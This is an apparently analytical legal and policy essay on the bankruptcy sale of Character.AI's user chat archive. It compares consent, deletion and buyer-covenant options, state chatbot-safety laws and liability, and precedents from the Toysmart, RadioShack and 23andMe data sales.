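Character Technologies plans to transfer the chats of everyone it counts as an adult, about 18.9 million US accounts by the states' figures. The court could protect these users by giving them a choice before the transfer or by limiting what Smirks and Pangs may do with the chats afterwards. A choice helps only users who learn of the sale and respond. Limits on the buyer can protect everyone, but someone has to enforce them, possibly for many years.

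### Four ways to give users a say

The weakest method is notice, in which the company tells users that a new owner will receive their chats. This gives them no choice, though a user who reads the notice may still be able to delete the account. Under an opt-out rule, the company also sets a deadline and withholds the chats of anyone who objects by then. Under opt-in consent, the company transfers only the chats of users who actively agree. A deletion right lets users require the company to erase their chats before the sale closes.

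If a user opts out, their chats stay with the bankrupt company, which then has to store or erase them. After a deletion, neither that company nor the buyer should have a copy.

| Method | If the user does nothing | The states' position | The November contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | The chats transfer | They object that later transfers could happen without notice | Does not rule it out |
| Opt-out | The chats transfer | The Illinois announcement does not list it as a request | Probably allows it, since silent users need not consent |
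| Opt-in consent | The chats stay out | The Illinois announcement does not list it as a request | Rules it out |
| Deletion before transfer | The chats transfer | They object that the plan gives users no way to do it | Does not clearly rule it out |

States took a stricter position in the 23andMe bankruptcy, insisting on "express, informed consent from each customer prior to transfer", according to Privacy Daily's *Nearly 20 States Bless 23andMe Sale After New Buyer Announced* (2025). The genetic-privacy laws behind that demand have few equivalents for chatbot conversations, but the states' broadest argument against Character.AI's sale also suggests a role for consent. If the sale is illegal because it breaks a promise to users, those users could release the company from the promise.

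The contract rules out opt-in consent because it calls for a court order that transfers the chats without anyone's further agreement. It leaves more room for the other methods because the seller could send notices, record objections and erase chats itself before closing, even though Smirks and Pangs also wanted an order that imposed no duties it had not accepted.

Timing is a bigger obstacle, because California's privacy act generally gives a business 45 days to respond to a deletion request and lets it extend that period. The company could therefore lawfully leave a request sent after November 16 unanswered on December 31, when it plans to close the sale. A right to delete before the transfer would work only if the judge set a shorter deadline or ordered the company to withhold every account with a pending request.

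### How the methods treat two users

Suppose a woman has talked with the same character since 2023 and wants to keep every chat, while a man who stopped using the app in 2024 has since changed his email address and never sees a notice of the sale.

Under notice, an opt-out rule or a right to delete, the woman can keep her chats by doing nothing. She can also keep them under opt-in consent if she sees the question in time. But if she spends most of December in hospital and misses the deadline, she could lose three years of conversations she wanted to keep.

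Only opt-in consent would keep the man's chats from going to the buyer. An opt-out rule treats his silence as agreement, even though he doesn't know he was asked. A right to request deletion after the sale closes hardly helps him, because he would have to send the request to a company he has never heard of.

Many accounts probably resemble his. Even if all of the roughly 12 million monthly users worldwide were American and had one account each, about 9 million US accounts would be inactive in a given month.

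### Would opt-in consent empty the platform?

The creditors and the buyer have a serious practical objection to opt-in consent. Many people ignore messages from online services, including people who would agree if they thought about it. The company would have to collect millions of answers in about three weeks while still losing money. Users who returned in January to an empty chat history might leave for a competitor. A buyer that expected this would pay less or withdraw, and the creditors would bear the loss. The creditors and the buyer can also argue that no law clearly requires such consent for most adults' chats.

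The number of accounts transferred could depend heavily on how the rule treats users who don't respond. Suppose, as a hypothetical, that 5 million of the 18.9 million accounts are active. When the company asks their owners for consent, 70% agree, 10% refuse and 20% don't answer. The owners of the other 13.9 million accounts never see the request. An opt-out rule would transfer 18.4 million accounts, while an opt-in rule would transfer only 3.5 million.

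Nearly all of the difference comes from inactive accounts, whose owners pay no subscriptions and see no advertisements, so losing them would hurt the company less than the creditors fear. Losing the million active users who ignored the question would do more damage, but the company could reduce that loss by asking users to choose when they open the app.

The company's defense also weakens the objection. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, it justified the transfer by the needs of existing users who want to keep using the service. If leaving out inactive accounts would greatly reduce the price, the buyer must value those accounts for another reason. It might hope that their owners will return, which is reasonable, or want their chats for training.

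The 23andMe case suggests that a sale can go ahead even after many customers leave. Customers deleted about 1.9 million accounts during the bankruptcy, or about one in eight, leaving about 13 million, according to the sale opinion of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri. The company still obtained a winning bid of $305 million. The comparison is limited because those customers had to act to leave, whereas opt-in consent excludes people unless they agree.

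The ombudsman in that case suggested a compromise that would suit Character.AI's archive better than a rushed vote before closing. The buyer could take control of the data but could not use any customer's data until that customer agreed. Under that arrangement, Smirks and Pangs would keep the old chats locked, and the woman could unlock hers the next time she opened the app, even in February. The man's chats would stay locked, and the buyer would erase them after a fixed period, perhaps a year.

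Under this compromise, the buyer would pay to store chats that it could not use, and hackers might still steal them. The buyer would also have to agree to the compromise under the November contract, because it places a duty on the new owner. But active users would keep their histories, and the buyer could not treat anyone's silence as permission to use what they had written.

### What the buyer could do after closing

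A duty to follow the existing privacy policy would prevent Smirks and Pangs from replacing it with much weaker terms on its first day. But if the new owner adopted the policy's clause on business transfers, which ConductAtlas' *Character.ai Privacy Policy* reproduces, it could rely on that clause in a later sale of its own. Character.AI has also disclosed that it trains models on users' interactions, so the existing policy may permit much of the training that concerns the states.

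Privacy policies also change, so an order could name the July 1, 2026 version and require users' consent before the buyer applies weaker terms to their older chats.

In October the states asked for advertising opt-outs that cover the whole account, as Rijo describes. Without a duty to honor earlier opt-outs, the buyer could reset users' choices and use their information for advertising until they opted out again.

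California law already requires a new owner to respect earlier opt-outs, but penalties come after the harm. In July 2025 the state announced a proposed $1.55 million settlement with Healthline Media, which it accused of ignoring opt-outs, among other violations. It was the largest settlement under California's privacy act at the time, according to Kelley Drye's *AG Chronicles* (2025). That amount is less than 5% of the winning bid for Character.AI, which was more than $32 million.

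Requiring the buyer to honor later deletion requests would help users who learn of the sale after it closes. Only 19 states had passed comprehensive privacy laws by March 2025, so users elsewhere may have no general right to make the buyer delete their chats. A sale order could give all users that right. The order would have to cover backups and contractors' copies, and deletion would still come too late if the buyer had already trained a model on the chats.

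A limit on use would do more for the man who left in 2024, because it would protect him even if he did nothing. The buyer could use old chats only to run the service. To continue a conversation, software gives the model some of the earlier messages along with the new one, which does not change the model. Training on the chats does change it, and the buyer could then use the changed model for other people or in another product. A court can therefore forbid training on old chats and still let the woman's character respond to what she wrote before.

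The order would have to define "run the service", because an operator could describe almost any training as an improvement to it. Without a limit, Smirks and Pangs could use the archive to build a new companion app or select advertisements based on what users had confessed. TechSpot explains that developers use long, emotionally candid dialogue to make chatbots sound more human and keep users engaged.

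The states' October condition on training relied on users' existing consent, so it would probably lead to a dispute about what users had accepted. Requiring new opt-in consent before any training on old chats would avoid much of that dispute.

The buyer could also resell the archive. Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, complained in the state's announcement of the objection, written by Duncan, that nothing would stop the buyer from "selling it again". In a letter to Judge Shannon quoted by Rijo, the Consumer Federation of America named "data brokers, advertising tech companies, and surveillance contractors" as the companies it thought most likely to abuse the chats.

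A simple ban on selling the chats would be easy to avoid. Smirks and Pangs could license a copy to another AI developer, or give the archive to a related company, a possibility the Illinois Attorney General raises. The owner of Smirks and Pangs could also sell the company itself, which would change who controls the archive without moving it to another company. An effective clause would cover all of these transactions.

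But an absolute ban could hurt the woman who wants her chats, because no new operator could take over her account if the business failed again. The order could instead forbid transferring the archive separately from the service, but allow the whole service to pass to an operator that agrees in writing to the same duties.

### The difference between a commitment and a covenant

Character Technologies has told users on its blog that the buyer is committed to high privacy standards, but that statement doesn't specify any action the buyer must take, a time period or a penalty. A covenant would be more specific. It could read, "Smirks and Pangs shall not use chats created before closing to train any AI model unless the user has given separate opt-in consent." A judge could compare the buyer's conduct with that sentence, whereas a breach of "high standards" would be hard to prove because people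 disagree about what the standards are.

If Smirks and Pangs made users a specific promise and broke it, a regulator could accuse it of deception. The seller's description of the buyer's attitude is weaker evidence for such a claim. The buyer could also change a voluntary policy for chats it collects in the future.

At the hearing, the judge can ask the buyer's lawyers which commitments they will accept as part of the order. If Smirks and Pangs only wants to operate the platform, a ban on selling the archive separately should be little burden. A limit on training may be a greater burden, and the buyer could reasonably ask for a clear definition and an end date.

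### Who could enforce the duties

A duty can come from the purchase agreement, the sale order, a settlement with the states, or general law. The same wording can be much stronger in one than in another.

| Source of the duty | Who could enforce it | After a second sale | In the buyer's own bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase agreement | The seller, and others if the contract gives them that right | Binds the next owner only if it takes on the duty | May become only a claim for money |
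| Sale order | The bankruptcy court, usually at the request of a party the order protects | Can require the next owner to accept the duty before it receives the chats | More durable, but a later judge may have to decide whether it survives another sale |
| Settlement with the states | The states that signed, and the court if its order includes the terms | Depends on the wording | States can usually still seek an order against misuse |
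| General privacy law | Attorneys general, and rarely users themselves | Applies to each new owner that the law covers | Continues to apply |

A covenant in the purchase agreement is better than a press statement, but the seller, Character Technologies, would have little reason to sue on users' behalf if the buyer broke it, because after closing it will have no app and will owe its remaining money to creditors. The two companies might also agree to waive the covenant. They could prevent a waiver by giving the states a right to enforce the covenant, or the judge could order the buyer to comply with it.

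A sale order can limit lawsuits long after the sale. General Motors sold most of its business to a new company under a 2009 order of a New York bankruptcy court. Years later, Texas sued the new company over data privacy, and the company asked the court to enforce the order. The court made Texas strike allegations from its lawsuit, according to White and Williams' *Bankruptcy Court Orders Texas to Strike Allegations In State Data Privacy Suit*.

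That case should encourage the states to put duties into the order, but it also shows that a buyer can use the order to protect itself against a state. If Judge Shannon gives Smirks and Pangs broad protection from old claims, he could also spell out its duties to users and let the attorneys general return to his court to enforce them. The duties would have to be precise, because judges are reluctant to punish a company for breaking an unclear order.

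A settlement would avoid the contractual objection to duties that the buyer has not accepted. In the 23andMe case, Delaware stopped opposing the sale after the parties revised the privacy language in the proposed order, although it still thought the sale might violate its laws. Privacy Daily's *More States Signal Their Approval of 23andMe Sale* (2025) reports that Alaska made its withdrawal conditional on similar changes. Some of Alaska's terms applied specifically to its residents. Forty-one states joined the November objection to Character.AI's sale, so a settlement limited to their residents would leave out users in the other nine.

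General privacy law applies to the buyer whether or not it agrees, and to later owners too, which makes it the most durable of the four sources. But it contains only the rules that legislatures have already passed. For example, it might let a Californian delete her chats but not stop the buyer from training a model on them first.

A second bankruptcy is a realistic risk for a business that was recently losing millions of dollars a month. Smirks and Pangs might then try to abandon its contractual promises and sell the archive free of them. Bankruptcy automatically pauses most lawsuits, but states could still enforce consumer protection law. They generally could not collect money outside the bankruptcy case.

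Judge Shannon could also require the buyer, Smirks and Pangs, to publish and keep a privacy policy that plainly prohibits selling chats apart from the service. Section 363(b)(1) restricts a bankrupt company's sale of personal data only if the company had a policy against transferring the data when it filed for bankruptcy. If Smirks and Pangs later went bankrupt, its policy would give users a much stronger claim to that protection than Character.AI's ambiguous clause does now.

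Users would depend less on all these promises if the buyer erased inactive accounts. The 23andMe ombudsman recommended that the buyer delete the accounts of customers who had not logged in for years and did not answer email prompts. A similar rule would protect the man who left Character.AI in 2024, even if the buyer later failed, as long as the buyer erased his chats before using or sharing them. If he came back after the deadline, he would no longer have his old conversations.

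## Safety rules for the platform and liability for past chats

Rules on stored chats would do little to protect a 14-year-old who first opens Character.AI in January 2027. The attorneys general therefore also argue that the company cannot hand over the app without the safeguards required by consumer protection and companion-chatbot laws. Smirks and Pangs wanted a court order that would impose no duties beyond those it had accepted and would clear it of liability for earlier chats.

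### The safeguards the states want

Five of the October conditions that Bot Mutiny lists concern how the service runs:

- Age checks must not rely only on the birth date a user declares.
- The service must restrict minors' open-ended chats.
- The owner must remove characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or attorneys.
- The service must have safeguards for users in a crisis.
- The owner must not mislead users about safety or about whether characters are human.

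Several states began investigating the company after a 2024 lawsuit over a teenager's death. They tried to negotiate terms with it on these problems but "could not reach agreement" before the bankruptcy. The sale gave them another chance to negotiate because the company needed a judge to approve it.

The states rely partly on their laws against unfair and deceptive practices, which mostly regulate how a business operates and don't usually stop anyone from selling it. The owner of a restaurant with health-code violations can sell it, and the inspector then deals with the new owner.

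The states have a better practical argument. The November contract included no safety rules for the period after closing. According to the Illinois Attorney General, it required the buyer to hire only one employee, the company's top lawyer. Age checks and crisis safeguards need staff, and Disney has offered jobs to many of the people who ran the service.

### Which chatbot laws apply, and when

The Illinois announcement does not name the companion-chatbot laws behind the states' argument. California and New York passed the main ones in 2025. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbot Developers Brace for Impending Wave of State Regulation*, both cover systems that simulate a continuing human-like relationship by asking for and remembering personal details. Character.AI fits that description well. The table adds three narrower laws on chatbots and health care.

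| Law | In force since | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| New York's AI companion law | November 5, 2025 | Detect suicidal thoughts and refer users to crisis services; remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human |
| California SB 243 | January 1, 2026 | Maintain and publish a protocol on suicide and self-harm; disclose that the chatbot is AI if users could be misled; remind known minors every three hours to take a break; take reasonable steps to keep sexually explicit content from them |
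| California AB 489 | January 1, 2026 | Do not imply that a licensed health professional is giving the AI's advice |
| Nevada AB 406 | July 1, 2025 | Do not claim that an AI system can provide professional mental health care |
| Utah HB 452 | May 7, 2025 | Disclose that a mental health chatbot is AI; do not sell or share its users' messages, with limited exceptions |

The New York and California laws in the table already apply, although TechSpot reports that chatbot laws in those states, Connecticut and Colorado take effect in January 2027. TechSpot may be referring to newer laws in New York and California, but it does not name any. SB 243's requirement that operators report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention does not start until July 1, 2027.

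If the date for the Connecticut and Colorado laws is right, they will take effect within weeks of the planned closing on December 31, and Smirks and Pangs would run the app under them from the start. The greater risk to the buyer is that it keeps the old practices and breaks the laws itself, though TechSpot suggests that a buyer could also inherit the company's exposure under them.

California and New York already forbid anyone to operate a companion chatbot without a suicide protocol, which gives the states' argument some support. The buyer will need a protocol on its first day, so the judge has good reason to ask whether the buyer is ready, though the laws don't make the transfer illegal.

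The laws also leave gaps. California's extra protections for minors apply only when the operator knows a user is a minor, so they do little for a child who claims to be an adult. Utah's law covers a general chatbot service only if its maker presents it as offering therapy or a reasonable person would believe it does. A character called "Therapist" might meet that test, while a fantasy character that listens to a user's problems probably would not.

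### The voluntary limit on users under 18

When Character.AI ended open-ended chats for minors in 2025, it called the changes "extraordinary steps" and "more conservative than our peers", according to Giella. In October, the states warned that the limit was voluntary and that a buyer could drop it at any time, Bot Mutiny reports. They also said minors could get around it.

The companion-chatbot laws that California and New York passed in 2025 do not ban open-ended chats for minors. Under those laws, the new owner could bring such chats back if it had a suicide protocol, gave the required reminders and followed California's rules on sexual content. The voluntary limit is therefore stricter in this respect than the laws the states would later enforce.

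Smirks and Pangs has not announced any plan to reverse the limit, but it might have a commercial reason to do so. It is buying a business that has been losing millions of dollars a month, and teenagers could bring in more subscriptions and advertising. But reversing it could also bring lawsuits and new state investigations, and some advertisers might stay away.

The company's promise to withhold minors' accounts keeps old accounts and their data from the buyer, but a 15-year-old who loses an account in December could open a new one in January. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* does not mention the limit on minors' chats.

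The limit is only one of the measures at risk. Giella reports that earlier in 2026 the company also announced more help for users who express suicidal thoughts, closer monitoring of conversations and a way to block other users. The law already requires some of the help for suicidal users, but a new owner might be free to drop the other measures.

### What a free and clear sale cuts off

Section 363(f) of the Bankruptcy Code lets a company sell property free of other people's "interest in such property" if the sale meets one of five conditions. For example, the holder of the interest may consent, or the law may allow the holder to be forced to accept money instead of the interest. A mortgage is clearly an interest in a building, but a family's claim over a harmful chat is less obviously an interest in an app.

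The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court whose decisions bind Delaware's bankruptcy judges, reads the phrase broadly. In 2003 it upheld a sale order that protected American Airlines from discrimination claims by employees of Trans World Airlines, whose business American had bought in 2001. The court reasoned that the claims arose from running the business being sold. It also reasoned that if the employees could collect from American, they would be paid ahead of creditors with higher priority, and future bidders would offer less.

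By the same reasoning, a family's claim over a 2025 conversation would arise from running Character.AI. So the finding the buyer wants on earlier "user interactions" is broad but not unusual for a Delaware sale.

The protection depends on fair notice. In 2016 the federal appeals court in New York refused to let General Motors' sale order block claims by owners of cars with faulty ignition switches, because the old company knew or should have known about the defect and had not notified those owners directly. The decision does not bind Judge Shannon, but families could make a similar argument. Character Technologies has users' email addresses and gave some of them risk scores, so it might have been able to identify people likely to have claims. The company could answer that a high risk score doesn't show that the service harmed the user, and that a public notice was enough for people who had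 never complained.

In section 363(o) of the Bankruptcy Code, Congress made an exception for some consumers, preserving borrowers' claims and defenses when a bankrupt company sells certain consumer loans. Cameron (2025), in *States Want Consumer Claims Saved In Solar Mosaic Sale*, reports that states asked a Texas bankruptcy judge to preserve consumer protection claims in the sale of a home solar lender's assets. This exception does not cover chatbot users, so Judge Shannon would have to put any similar protection for them in the order himself.

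### Why the sale does not permit future violations

States can also lose claims for money. The federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law was one of the losing parties in the Trans World Airlines case. A state that wants penalties for what Character Technologies did in 2025 will therefore probably have to claim them from the bankrupt company.

A state's power to stop continuing harm is different. In 1993 the Third Circuit held that New Jersey could still require a bankrupt company to clean up hazardous waste it had left behind, because the state was dealing with an ongoing danger rather than collecting a debt. That case was about the bankrupt company's own duty, not a buyer's, but the distinction also helps the states here because if a character still poses as a doctor after the sale, the new owner is the one offering it to users.

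The New York appeals court likewise said in the General Motors case that the sale order did not cover claims based on the new company's own conduct. The table applies these rules to four invented examples. It assumes that the sale closes on December 31, 2026, the judge grants the liability finding, and people with claims receive proper notice.

| Event | Claim against the old company | Claim against Smirks and Pangs |
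|---|---|---|
| A character encourages a boy to hurt himself in 2025 | Yes, paid from the bankrupt company's money | Probably not |
| A "doctor" character created in 2024 is still online in February 2027 | For the time before closing | For the time after closing |
| A girl starts talking to a character in December 2026, and it encourages her to hurt herself in February 2027 | Only if the December chats were also harmful | Yes, for the February chats |
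| The new owner restores open-ended chats for minors in March 2027 | No | Only if the change breaks a law in force |

In the third example, the girl's lawyers might want to use the December chats to show that the buyer should have recognized the danger. The buyer could object that this makes it liable for earlier conversations. A clear order would let courts consider old chats as evidence of what the buyer knew, even if nobody could claim damages from the buyer for those chats.

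### Kentucky's lawsuit

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its founders on January 8, 2026, in state court in Franklin County. Kentucky called it the first US regulatory lawsuit against a chatbot company (Swift, 2026, *Kentucky suit against Character.AI is first state-level case over chatbots in US*).

Kentucky alleges in its complaint that the company put profits ahead of children's safety and had no effective age checks or chat filters, and that children saw sexually explicit material and content about substance abuse as a result. The attorney general's announcement also mentions the deaths of two children, in Colorado and Florida, according to Frankfurt Kurnit. Kentucky bases its case on its consumer protection and data privacy acts, among other laws. The privacy act took effect only a week before the lawsuit, so it probably gives little support to claims about earlier years.

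Kentucky wants a court order that changes how the service runs, as well as damages and civil penalties. The sale would affect these demands differently.

Character Technologies would still be a defendant after the sale closed. Kentucky could continue its case but would have to collect any money through the bankruptcy. If creditors without collateral received 20 cents on the dollar, for example, a $10 million penalty would bring the state $2 million. Ordering the company to change the app would achieve little because it would no longer run the app.

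The founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, are not bankrupt, so Kentucky can keep pursuing them. In an earlier case, nine attorneys general opposed a bankruptcy plan that would have protected the owners of Purdue Pharma, the maker of the painkiller OxyContin, from lawsuits. They argued that the court could not stop states from enforcing their laws, according to the Oregon Department of Justice. The Supreme Court rejected the plan in 2024 because the Bankruptcy Code did not allow it to release the owners from claims without the claimants' consent. The case concerned a reorganization plan, not a sale, but the ruling helps Kentucky by making it harder for the founders to use their old company's bankruptcy to block claims against them.

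Smirks and Pangs is not among the defendants that Frankfurt Kurnit and The Record describe. Kentucky could add it to the case or file a new one over what happens after closing. The existing complaint would help because it gave every bidder notice of the alleged dangers. But Kentucky would have to distinguish the buyer's conduct from the old company's, or the buyer could ask the bankruptcy court to enforce the sale order.

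Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* describes the complaint as a template other states could adapt to their own laws.

### Sale order or ordinary enforcement?

The case for leaving safety to ordinary enforcement is fairly strong. A bankruptcy judge has little experience supervising age checks, and a detailed order could soon be out of date. It would also bind Smirks and Pangs but not its competitors, whose companion apps pose the same dangers. The judge also has weaker legal authority over safety. Section 363(b)(1) requires him to consider the conditions of certain data sales, but it does not mention suicide protocols or chatbots posing as doctors.

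Ordinary enforcement is slow, however. Kentucky's case was still unresolved nine months later, when the company filed for bankruptcy. If the buyer restored minors' chats in January, a state might need months to investigate and persuade a court to intervene, and it might have no specific law against the change. The buyer is asking the bankruptcy court for broad protection from past claims, so the judge has good reason to ask how it will run the service.

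Some conditions fit a sale order better than others. A duty to remove characters that claim to be doctors can be stated briefly, and a court can easily check compliance. The choice of age-checking technology needs regular review, so regulators are better placed to oversee it. The judge could also require the buyer to keep the limit on minors' chats for a year and give the states 90 days' notice before changing it. This would still go beyond the 2025 companion-chatbot laws, and the buyer might refuse, but it would give legislatures and attorneys general time to act.

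The states will probably find it easiest to get a sentence in the sale order preserving their power to enforce the law against the new owner for its conduct after closing. Sale orders often include similar wording for government regulators. The sentence would add no safety rule and would leave the buyer protected from old claims, so a buyer that intends to obey the law would have little reason to oppose it.

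## How earlier bankruptcies limited the sale of customer data

Bankrupt companies have accepted some of the conditions that the attorneys general want for Character.AI's chats, and one judge refused the strictest. The relevant cases are those of the online toy shop Toysmart in 2000, the electronics chain RadioShack in 2015 and the genetic-testing company 23andMe in 2025. RadioShack's case is especially relevant because Judge Shannon, who will rule on Character.AI's sale, also handled it.

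### Toysmart

Toysmart announced on May 22, 2000 that it was closing and selling its assets. Its customer records included names, addresses, billing information and shopping preferences. Its privacy policy promised that such information "is never shared with a third party", a much stronger promise than Character.AI's line about not selling data for money. TRUSTe, a nonprofit that had licensed its privacy seal to Toysmart, told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) about a possible breach of the policy. FTC staff found that Toysmart was offering its customer list for sale, and the commission sued to stop it. Toysmart's creditors filed the petition that put it into bankruptcy.

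The two sides settled in July. The terms the FTC (2000) announced would have let Toysmart sell the list only with its whole website, and only to a "qualified buyer", meaning a company in a related market that agreed to take over Toysmart's obligations for the list. The buyer would have had to follow the old privacy policy and get customers' opt-in consent before making material changes to it.

Toysmart also agreed to destroy the personal information it had collected from children without a parent's consent, according to CNNMoney's *FTC, Toysmart.com settle* (2000). The federal children's privacy law, COPPA, had taken effect three months earlier. But the settlement gave other customers neither notice of a sale nor a chance to block it, as *FTC vs. Toysmart* (2001) points out.

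The commissioners disagreed about whether this was enough. *Statement of Commissioner Mozelle W. Thompson* defended the terms as consistent with Toysmart's policy. *Statement of Commissioner Sheila F. Anthony* objected that they put business concerns ahead of consumers' privacy. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* noted that the commission had asked a court to declare any transfer to a third party illegal and had then agreed to allow one. The states' broadest argument against Character.AI's sale is in similar tension with their fallback terms.

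Nobody bought Toysmart's customer list under the settlement. In August, Judge Carol Kenner, who was handling the bankruptcy, postponed a ruling until there was a buyer the creditors would accept, according to InternetNews' *Settlement Reached in Toysmart List Case*. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong describes her decision as a refusal to accept the settlement.

In January 2001, Buena Vista Internet Group, a Disney subsidiary that already owned 60% of Toysmart, agreed to pay the creditors $50,000 to have Toysmart's customer list destroyed. Judge Kenner approved the payment but did not let Buena Vista take the list. Toysmart's lawyers had to keep it until all creditors' claims were settled and then destroy it. The same approach could work for the minors' chats that Character Technologies withholds from a sale.

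### RadioShack

RadioShack filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on February 5, 2015 with data on 117 million consumers, equal to 37% of the US population. Its privacy policy barred it from selling their information to third parties. Carlton Fields' *RadioShack's Consumer Data* explains that Texas objected that a sale would break that promise and so violate states' consumer protection laws. Another 37 attorneys general raised similar concerns. AT&T and Verizon also opposed the sale because many of the records were about people who had bought the carriers' products at RadioShack, according to Multichannel Merchant's *Radio Shack Agrees To Destroy Most of Customer Data*.

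RadioShack offered bidders only part of the customer data it held. CIO's *RadioShack, US states reach agreement on sale of customer data* reports that the company offered 67 million names with postal addresses, about 8.3 million of which also had an email address. It also offered another 200,000 email addresses without a postal address.

The auction took place before the parties resolved the privacy dispute. General Wireless, a subsidiary of RadioShack's largest shareholder, won the brand and the customer data with a bid of about $26 million. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Agreement Reached on Sale of Consumer Data in RadioShack Bankruptcy*, Judge Shannon had already said he would not approve a sale without sufficient assurances on privacy. The company and several attorneys general then negotiated for nine hours, with the court's privacy ombudsman mediating.

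Their agreement divided the data into three groups:

- RadioShack would destroy most of it, including payment card numbers, Social Security numbers, telephone numbers and dates of birth.
- General Wireless could receive email addresses only from customers who had asked for product information in the previous two years. These customers had a week after receiving notice to opt out.
- The buyer could also receive some other customer information, but only a small number of fields from each record.

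Reports differ on how large the last reduction in RadioShack's customer data was. Hogan Lovells' *State AGs Demand Changes to Bankrupt Radio Shack's Use of Customer Data* says that 170 data points per customer were cut to seven. SC Magazine's *RadioShack, state coalition reach terms on sale of customer data* says that the buyer received seven of 21 proposed fields of transaction information. The figure of 170 may count everything in the database, and the figure of 21 only the purchase records that RadioShack had offered.

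General Wireless also had to follow RadioShack's old privacy policy, including its ban on selling the information to others. Judge Shannon approved the agreement, according to the Rhode Island Government.

The attorneys general can cite RadioShack's bankruptcy as evidence that privacy conditions need not ruin a sale. CNNMoney's *RadioShack sale protects most customer data* (2015) put the price after the agreement at $26.2 million, about the same as the winning bid, so the buyer still wanted the business without most of the customer data. But RadioShack's brand and online shop had value without old customer records, whereas a companion app may lose users if their chat histories disappear.

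The states' legal theory was similar to the one they now use against Character Technologies. The parties settled, so Judge Shannon did not have to rule on it. In RadioShack, he was willing to hold up a completed auction until the parties dealt with privacy, but the case does not show how he would rule if they failed to agree.

### The states' case against the 23andMe sale

23andMe held its customers' saliva samples, DNA results, health surveys and family information. In 2023 hackers obtained personal data on about 7 million customers. The company's privacy policy allowed it to sell personal data along with the business, but the policy also assured customers that they controlled their genetic information.

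Twenty-seven states and the District of Columbia set out their arguments on June 9, 2025 in *The States' Objection to the Debtors' Proposed Sale of Customers' Assets* (2025). They did not oppose every sale, but wanted each customer's express consent before that customer's data changed hands. They argued as follows:

1. A company has no greater rights over its property in bankruptcy than it had before, and state law defines those rights.
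2. People have a common-law right to control their saliva, their DNA and related personal information. The company therefore cannot transfer any of it without their consent.
3. Statutes in some states require separate consent for a transfer, so ticking a box at sign-up is not enough. In Florida, transferring someone's DNA results without express consent can be a crime.
4. The company's own promises require consent. Until June 2022 its policy ruled out selling individual data for research without it, and the company could not replace that promise for existing customers unless they opted in to the new one.

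The second step was the least settled, and the states acknowledged that courts were still working out how to describe such rights. The third was the strongest because it relied on statutes written for genetic-testing companies. The fourth depended on a 2004 Federal Trade Commission decision involving the company Gateway Learning. This step would also help Character.AI's longtime users if earlier versions of the policy promised them more.

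The states also argued that the contract mislabeled the deal by calling it a "change in ownership" and denying that it was a sale or transfer of customer data. They conceded that buying the company's shares could arguably change its owner without transferring the data, but the buyer would then also take on the company's liability for the 2023 breach. The final deal was a sale of shares, but the buyer avoided most of that liability.

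### How the winning bidder changed

The U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the Eastern District of Missouri's *Memorandum Opinion* describes an auction of 23andMe's business with seven bidders and an opening bid of $52 million. Regeneron, a drug company, won in May with a bid of $256 million. The backup bidder, at $146 million, was TTAM Research Institute, a nonprofit that Anne Wojcicki, 23andMe's co-founder and former chief executive, had set up to buy the business.

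After the auction closed, TTAM offered $305 million. The company asked the court to approve another round of bidding, which took place on June 13. Regeneron did not raise its offer, and TTAM became the buyer. Four days earlier, the states had filed their objection, which covered both bidders' contracts.

The states reacted very differently to Wojcicki's nonprofit, TTAM, than to the drug company. Twenty-six states and the District of Columbia agreed to support the sale to TTAM, and Alaska and Delaware withdrew their objections. According to the court's *Order (I) Approving (A) the Debtors' Entry into the Sale Transaction Documents* (2025), the supporting group consented because Wojcicki was 23andMe's largest shareholder and would fund and run the buyer, and because the customer data would not move to new systems or become visible to new people.

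Their support covered only the sale to TTAM. In *AG Sunday Supports Proposed Sale of 23andMe that would Protect Consumers' DNA*, Pennsylvania's attorney general wrote that the group still objected to putting consumers' DNA in a bankruptcy auction. The order let the states raise their objections again if that sale failed and the company turned to Regeneron. The attorneys general could ask for the same clause in Character.AI's case, since any commitments Smirks and Pangs makes might not bind the backup bidder, Immersive Holdings.

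California, Kentucky, Tennessee, Texas and Utah continued to oppose the 23andMe sale. Kentucky asked for the order to require every Kentucky customer's express consent before a transfer, as Privacy Daily reported, and Utah joined that request.

### What the buyer promised

TTAM agreed to keep the privacy policy that was in force when 23andMe filed for bankruptcy. Customers would keep the right to delete their accounts and to withdraw from research permanently. TTAM also promised to:

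- limit later mergers, bankruptcy transactions and sales of the data;
- obey privacy laws even where nonprofits are exempt, as the states had asked in their objection;
- keep personal information from insurance companies;
- create a consumer privacy advisory board within 90 days of closing;
- pay for two years of identity-theft monitoring.

The court put the main duties into the sale order. Before using personal information for a new purpose, the buyer had to notify the people affected and obtain any consent that privacy law required. Outside auditors had to check its security every year, and state regulators could ask for a confidential summary. TTAM also agreed to report on customers' problems with deleting their accounts, which would help show whether the deletion right worked.

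The final improvements the states negotiated applied only to residents of states that joined the settlement. Alaska obtained an unusual extra term for its residents who had not opted in to research. TTAM had to use access controls to keep their data from anyone else unless they gave informed consent within 12 months.

The attorneys general also obtained a paragraph, almost identical to one in their June 9 objection, that preserved their power to enforce the law against TTAM for its conduct after the sale. In exchange, the order protected TTAM from liability for the old company's earlier violations, including claims under privacy laws. Smirks and Pangs wanted similar protection, so Judge Shannon could grant it and still impose detailed duties on the buyer.

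### Why the judge approved the sale

The ombudsman, Neil Richards, filed his report on June 11, when Regeneron and TTAM were still competing to buy 23andMe. The report was more than 200 pages long, according to Loeb & Loeb's *23andMe Bankruptcy* (2025). Richards could not determine with certainty whether the sale was consistent with 23andMe's privacy policies. He recommended getting separate consent from every customer, partly because customers had written to him about their worries, according to The Record's *23andMe privacy ombudsman recommends company obtains consent for sale of customer data*.

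Judge Walsh first had to decide whether state genetic-privacy laws already required that consent. The company planned to transfer the data to a new, wholly owned subsidiary and then sell the subsidiary's shares to TTAM.

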